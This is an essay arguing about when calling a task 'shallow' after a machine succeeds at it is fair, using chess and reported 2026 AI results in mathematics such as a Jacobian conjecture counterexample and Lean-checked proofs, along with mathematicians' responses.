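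In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and a whole match in 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. After the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He did not think less of Kasparov's mind. Bruce Weber's article, *Mean Chess-Playing Computer Tears at Meaning of Thought* (1996), reports that he said a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

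### Fair and unfair changes of mind

Hofstadter gave up a belief he had committed himself to when Deep Blue refuted it, which is how people ought to treat a failed prediction. He also had evidence beyond the result, since Deep Blue's engineers could explain how it chose its moves.

His conclusion was slightly too broad. Deep Blue showed that excellent chess doesn't require general intelligence, but not that chess is shallow. The machine replaced a grandmaster's thought with an enormous amount of calculation, so it wasn't relying on a few surface features of the position.

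A critic might say in 1990 that translation takes real understanding, and in 2020, when programs translate well, that it evidently never did. The critic may be right about translation, but if they would have said this about any task a machine had learned, we learn nothing about translation from the verdict. We can find out by asking the critic, before the next success, what would change their mind. Hofstadter did change his mind, saying in a 2023 interview that language models had made some of his core beliefs collapse.

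### A rule for verdicts of shallowness

A critic who calls a task shallow should be able to name a simple method that can do it, and altered cases on which the machine will fail. The critic should name these before the machine succeeds, or support them with evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's success.

Some verdicts from earlier cases meet this standard. Rangel and Davalos's word count, a simple method for scoring school essays, did much worse on a new topic. Gururangan and colleagues reached their verdict after language models had done well at judging pairs of sentences, but their classifier, which saw only half of each question, provided independent evidence.

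Hofstadter's verdict on chess also holds up fairly well if we read it as the claim that chess doesn't need general intelligence. Shannon had described the method, searching through possible moves, in 1950. If the rules had been changed so that knights jumped three squares instead of two, Kasparov could have started playing at once, but Deep Blue's engineers would have had to redesign its chips.

The rule has to exclude answers like "pattern matching", which is not a simple method because nobody could build a program from that description. It may also describe what brains do. Experts need to try the altered cases too, since we learn little about the machine from a case that everyone fails.

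The rule is too strict for some tasks. The carrying method for long multiplication works for every pair of numbers, so changing the numbers won't make a calculator fail. We can prove this, so the method alone is enough to settle the matter.

A verdict that fails the rule may still be true, because the task may have a shortcut that nobody has found. But until someone finds one, calling the task shallow is a guess, and the machine's success is at least as good a reason to think the machine is capable as to think the task is shallow.

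### What machines proved in 2026

In another 1958 paper, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They were far too optimistic about the date, but people evidently regarded proving theorems as a mark of intelligence long before machines were any good at it.

In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That score alone does not settle the usual doubts about a saturated benchmark, including whether the answers leaked into the training data.

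The answer to an unsolved problem can't leak into a model's training data. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Because the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, the model needed an infinite family of arrangements, rather than a single one, and an argument that covered them all. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the result as a significant autonomous AI contribution.

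The most striking result of the summer is one that readers can partly check for themselves. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives, tells us whether the map can be undone close to a given point. The Jacobian conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the map can be undone everywhere, so no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced this map:

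F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, C is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. So the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

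The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map is very quick to check, but finding it looks miraculous. The determinant of a map like this could have degree as high as 18, so 1,329 of its coefficients have to vanish (Tao writes 1,299, apparently a slip). A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so three have only 360. Tao therefore thinks brute force is highly unlikely to have found the map.

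Mathematicians have since found a reason why it works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Given only the cubic, we usually can't tell which pair it came from, because any of its three linear factors could have been the linear polynomial, so three points land in the same place. But if the two polynomials have no root in common, a small change to the cubic can't mix up their roots, so the multiplication can be undone locally. The remaining step is to show that a suitable set of these pairs can be identified with ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that step by calculation, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

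### Were they mostly lucky guesses?

The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* suggests discounting such results because a proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample requires one object and "permission to keep guessing until you have it". This criticism is better than most because it names both a method (guess and check) and the cases where that method should fail (true statements, which need proofs). If the criticism were right, counterexamples should make up a much larger share of AI's results than of people's.

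Binder (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts, which excludes obscure questions that few people have tried to answer.

| Rank of problem | Solutions in 1975–2025 | Solutions since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

By early December, AI systems, sometimes working with people, had resolved 32 of the top 100 problems in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Contrary to the prediction, explicit counterexamples made up a smaller share of the AI results in the top 300 (a fifth) than of the results people had obtained over the previous decade (a quarter), and disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both.

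The same is true of the largest single release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems on 6 October, and that 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. One of the papers concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros lie on the centre line of a strip that runs from 0 to 1. Nobody had been able to exclude zeros from any band of fixed width inside the strip until the model excluded them from everything beyond 7/8. On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had produced with Claude.

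### Why a checked proof isn't an imitation

A chatbot passes for a therapist because its replies look like a therapist's, but a proof of an open problem can't succeed that way because there is no expert's answer for it to resemble. Many of the new results also come with a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step follows from definitions and earlier results. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a Lean version at 42% for the October release.

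Length, confident phrasing and a professional tone can influence a human judge but don't affect the checker. A mathematical equivalent of the BABEL essays would fail at the first step that didn't follow. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is easy for the zeta result because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

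Nobody has explained these results with a crude baseline either. The obvious one, trying every possibility, would have taken more computing power than the models had. Binder estimates an average cost of about $110 per problem for nine results with usable data, excluding outliers such as the Navier–Stokes problem, which cost about $2.7 million.

A sceptic could still suspect that the problems models solve are the shallow ones. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, fewer than one in ten. The suspicion would be more than hindsight if the sceptic could name a surface feature of the solved problems, such as how many papers discuss them or how short their statements are, and use it to predict which of the others models will solve next. This test takes little work, and OpenAI's rivals will keep producing results to check the predictions against.

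### Testing the claim about the written record

Collins and Thorne hold that language models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down solutions, and that models fail on questions nobody has discussed in writing. They accept that models match PhD students at searching the literature, but not at original thought.

In 2025 the evidence from mathematics supported people who call a task shallow after a machine has done it, because a simple method, looking up the answer, was enough for some problems. Binder recalls that in October OpenAI announced solutions to ten Erdős problems that turned out to be in the literature already. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes similar cases on the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps track of such problems. The site marked 111 of them as solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those had been solved years earlier.

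The simplest version of the claim, that models can give only answers people have already written, is false. Claude Fable helped to solve the Jacobian conjecture while the written record Claude had learned from still listed it as open. When Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery, Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

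Collins and Thorne made a better reply before these results. They call some sciences hypernormal, meaning that by the end of a PhD, everyone in the field agrees so fully about procedures and assumptions that research consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to such a science. Their example is molecular biology, but mathematics seems to fit better, because mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is valid, and their open problems are puzzles already set in writing.

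People who call the task shallow could also argue that the techniques came from the literature, even if the answers didn't. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in May that AI systems were mostly reusing published techniques. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier sorts the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Even the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

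But people also do mathematics by reusing known techniques. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), mentions the common view that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his own is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he says, could not be further apart, and he calls those solutions deeply creative. The literature already contained the trick but not the idea of using it on those problems. If a proof needs five techniques in the right order, chosen from 1,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and choosing well among them is a large part of what people mean by mathematical talent.

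According to Collins and Thorne, only time and resources limit hypernormal research, not the need for creativity. But mathematicians had decades to work on the Jacobian conjecture and didn't find the answer, so either mathematics isn't hypernormal or hypernormal puzzles can require what we would normally call creativity. Collins and Thorne also say that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. Unless they can identify those fields in advance, no future success by a computer could count against their theory.

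A narrower claim still stands, that models will do badly where specialists share their knowledge only in conversation. A sense of which questions are worth asking may depend on such knowledge, although the validity of a proof doesn't.

### Was proving ever the point?

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose questions, explain answers and decide which results matter. The 2026 results are little evidence of whether machines can choose questions, because the models mostly worked on problems that people had already posed. The results also show that a proof can explain very little. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages, together with 17 million lines of Lean. A computer can check the Lean code, but nobody will learn why the hypothesis is true by reading it.

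In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on the subject. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) quotes a passage that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to *100+ reactions*, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are, though he is sad that solving problems no longer sets them apart.

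Others distrust this line of defence. Sauer warns that if mathematicians retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities, their role will keep shrinking. Gowers, a Fields medallist, says that some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and use understanding to do so. He counts himself among the problem-solvers and doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is what matters, but points out that the profession has always rewarded people for results. He finds it strange to reward results for decades and then blame machines for producing them efficiently.

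Mathematicians emphasized understanding before machines could prove things, so the emphasis is not an excuse they invented afterward. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Gowers described his spectrum of attitudes about 25 years ago. The claim that a mathematician's role includes more than proving therefore satisfies the rule on timing.

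The claim that proving was never the real work is hard to square with how mathematicians treated proofs before 2026. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who had done what OpenAI's model did would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". If proofs were only a by-product of the real work, it would be odd to give the highest honours to the people who produced them. Nobody who now plays down proving has named a simple method for doing it.

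Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that people judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, and nobody now gets credit for long division. But as a definition of mathematical ability, it would put Tesler's saying into practice by excluding whatever machines learned to do, so no success could ever count in their favour.

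Enthusiasts for AI can also call a task shallow too quickly. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes in the other of the *Two responses* that if celebrated problems turn out not to be especially difficult in the age of AI, that would itself be a discovery. But it would be a discovery only about how difficult the problems are for machines with plenty of computing power. Chess, for example, isn't a shallow game even though it is now easy for a phone.

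Mathematicians who stress the parts of their role other than proving have listed those duties, but most have not yet made a prediction that could turn out wrong about how badly machines will do them. There are signs that machines explain less well than they prove. Henry Wilton, also in *100+ reactions*, judged from a quick look that the quality of OpenAI's write-ups varied wildly. But OpenAI published 722 papers at once, so it may not have asked for good explanations.

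Experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could give graduate students a new theorem with an explanation by either a mathematician or a model, chosen at random, and ask them to adapt the proof to a slightly different statement. They could collect 50 new questions in some field from specialists and 50 from a model, mix them up, and see after five years which had led to work that other people used. They could ask specialists and a model to rank the October papers by importance and compare the rankings with how mathematicians use the papers over the next decade.

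The mathematicians might be right about all three, but judging importance looks like the riskiest for them to defend, since Spangher and colleagues' model could already predict citations fairly well.
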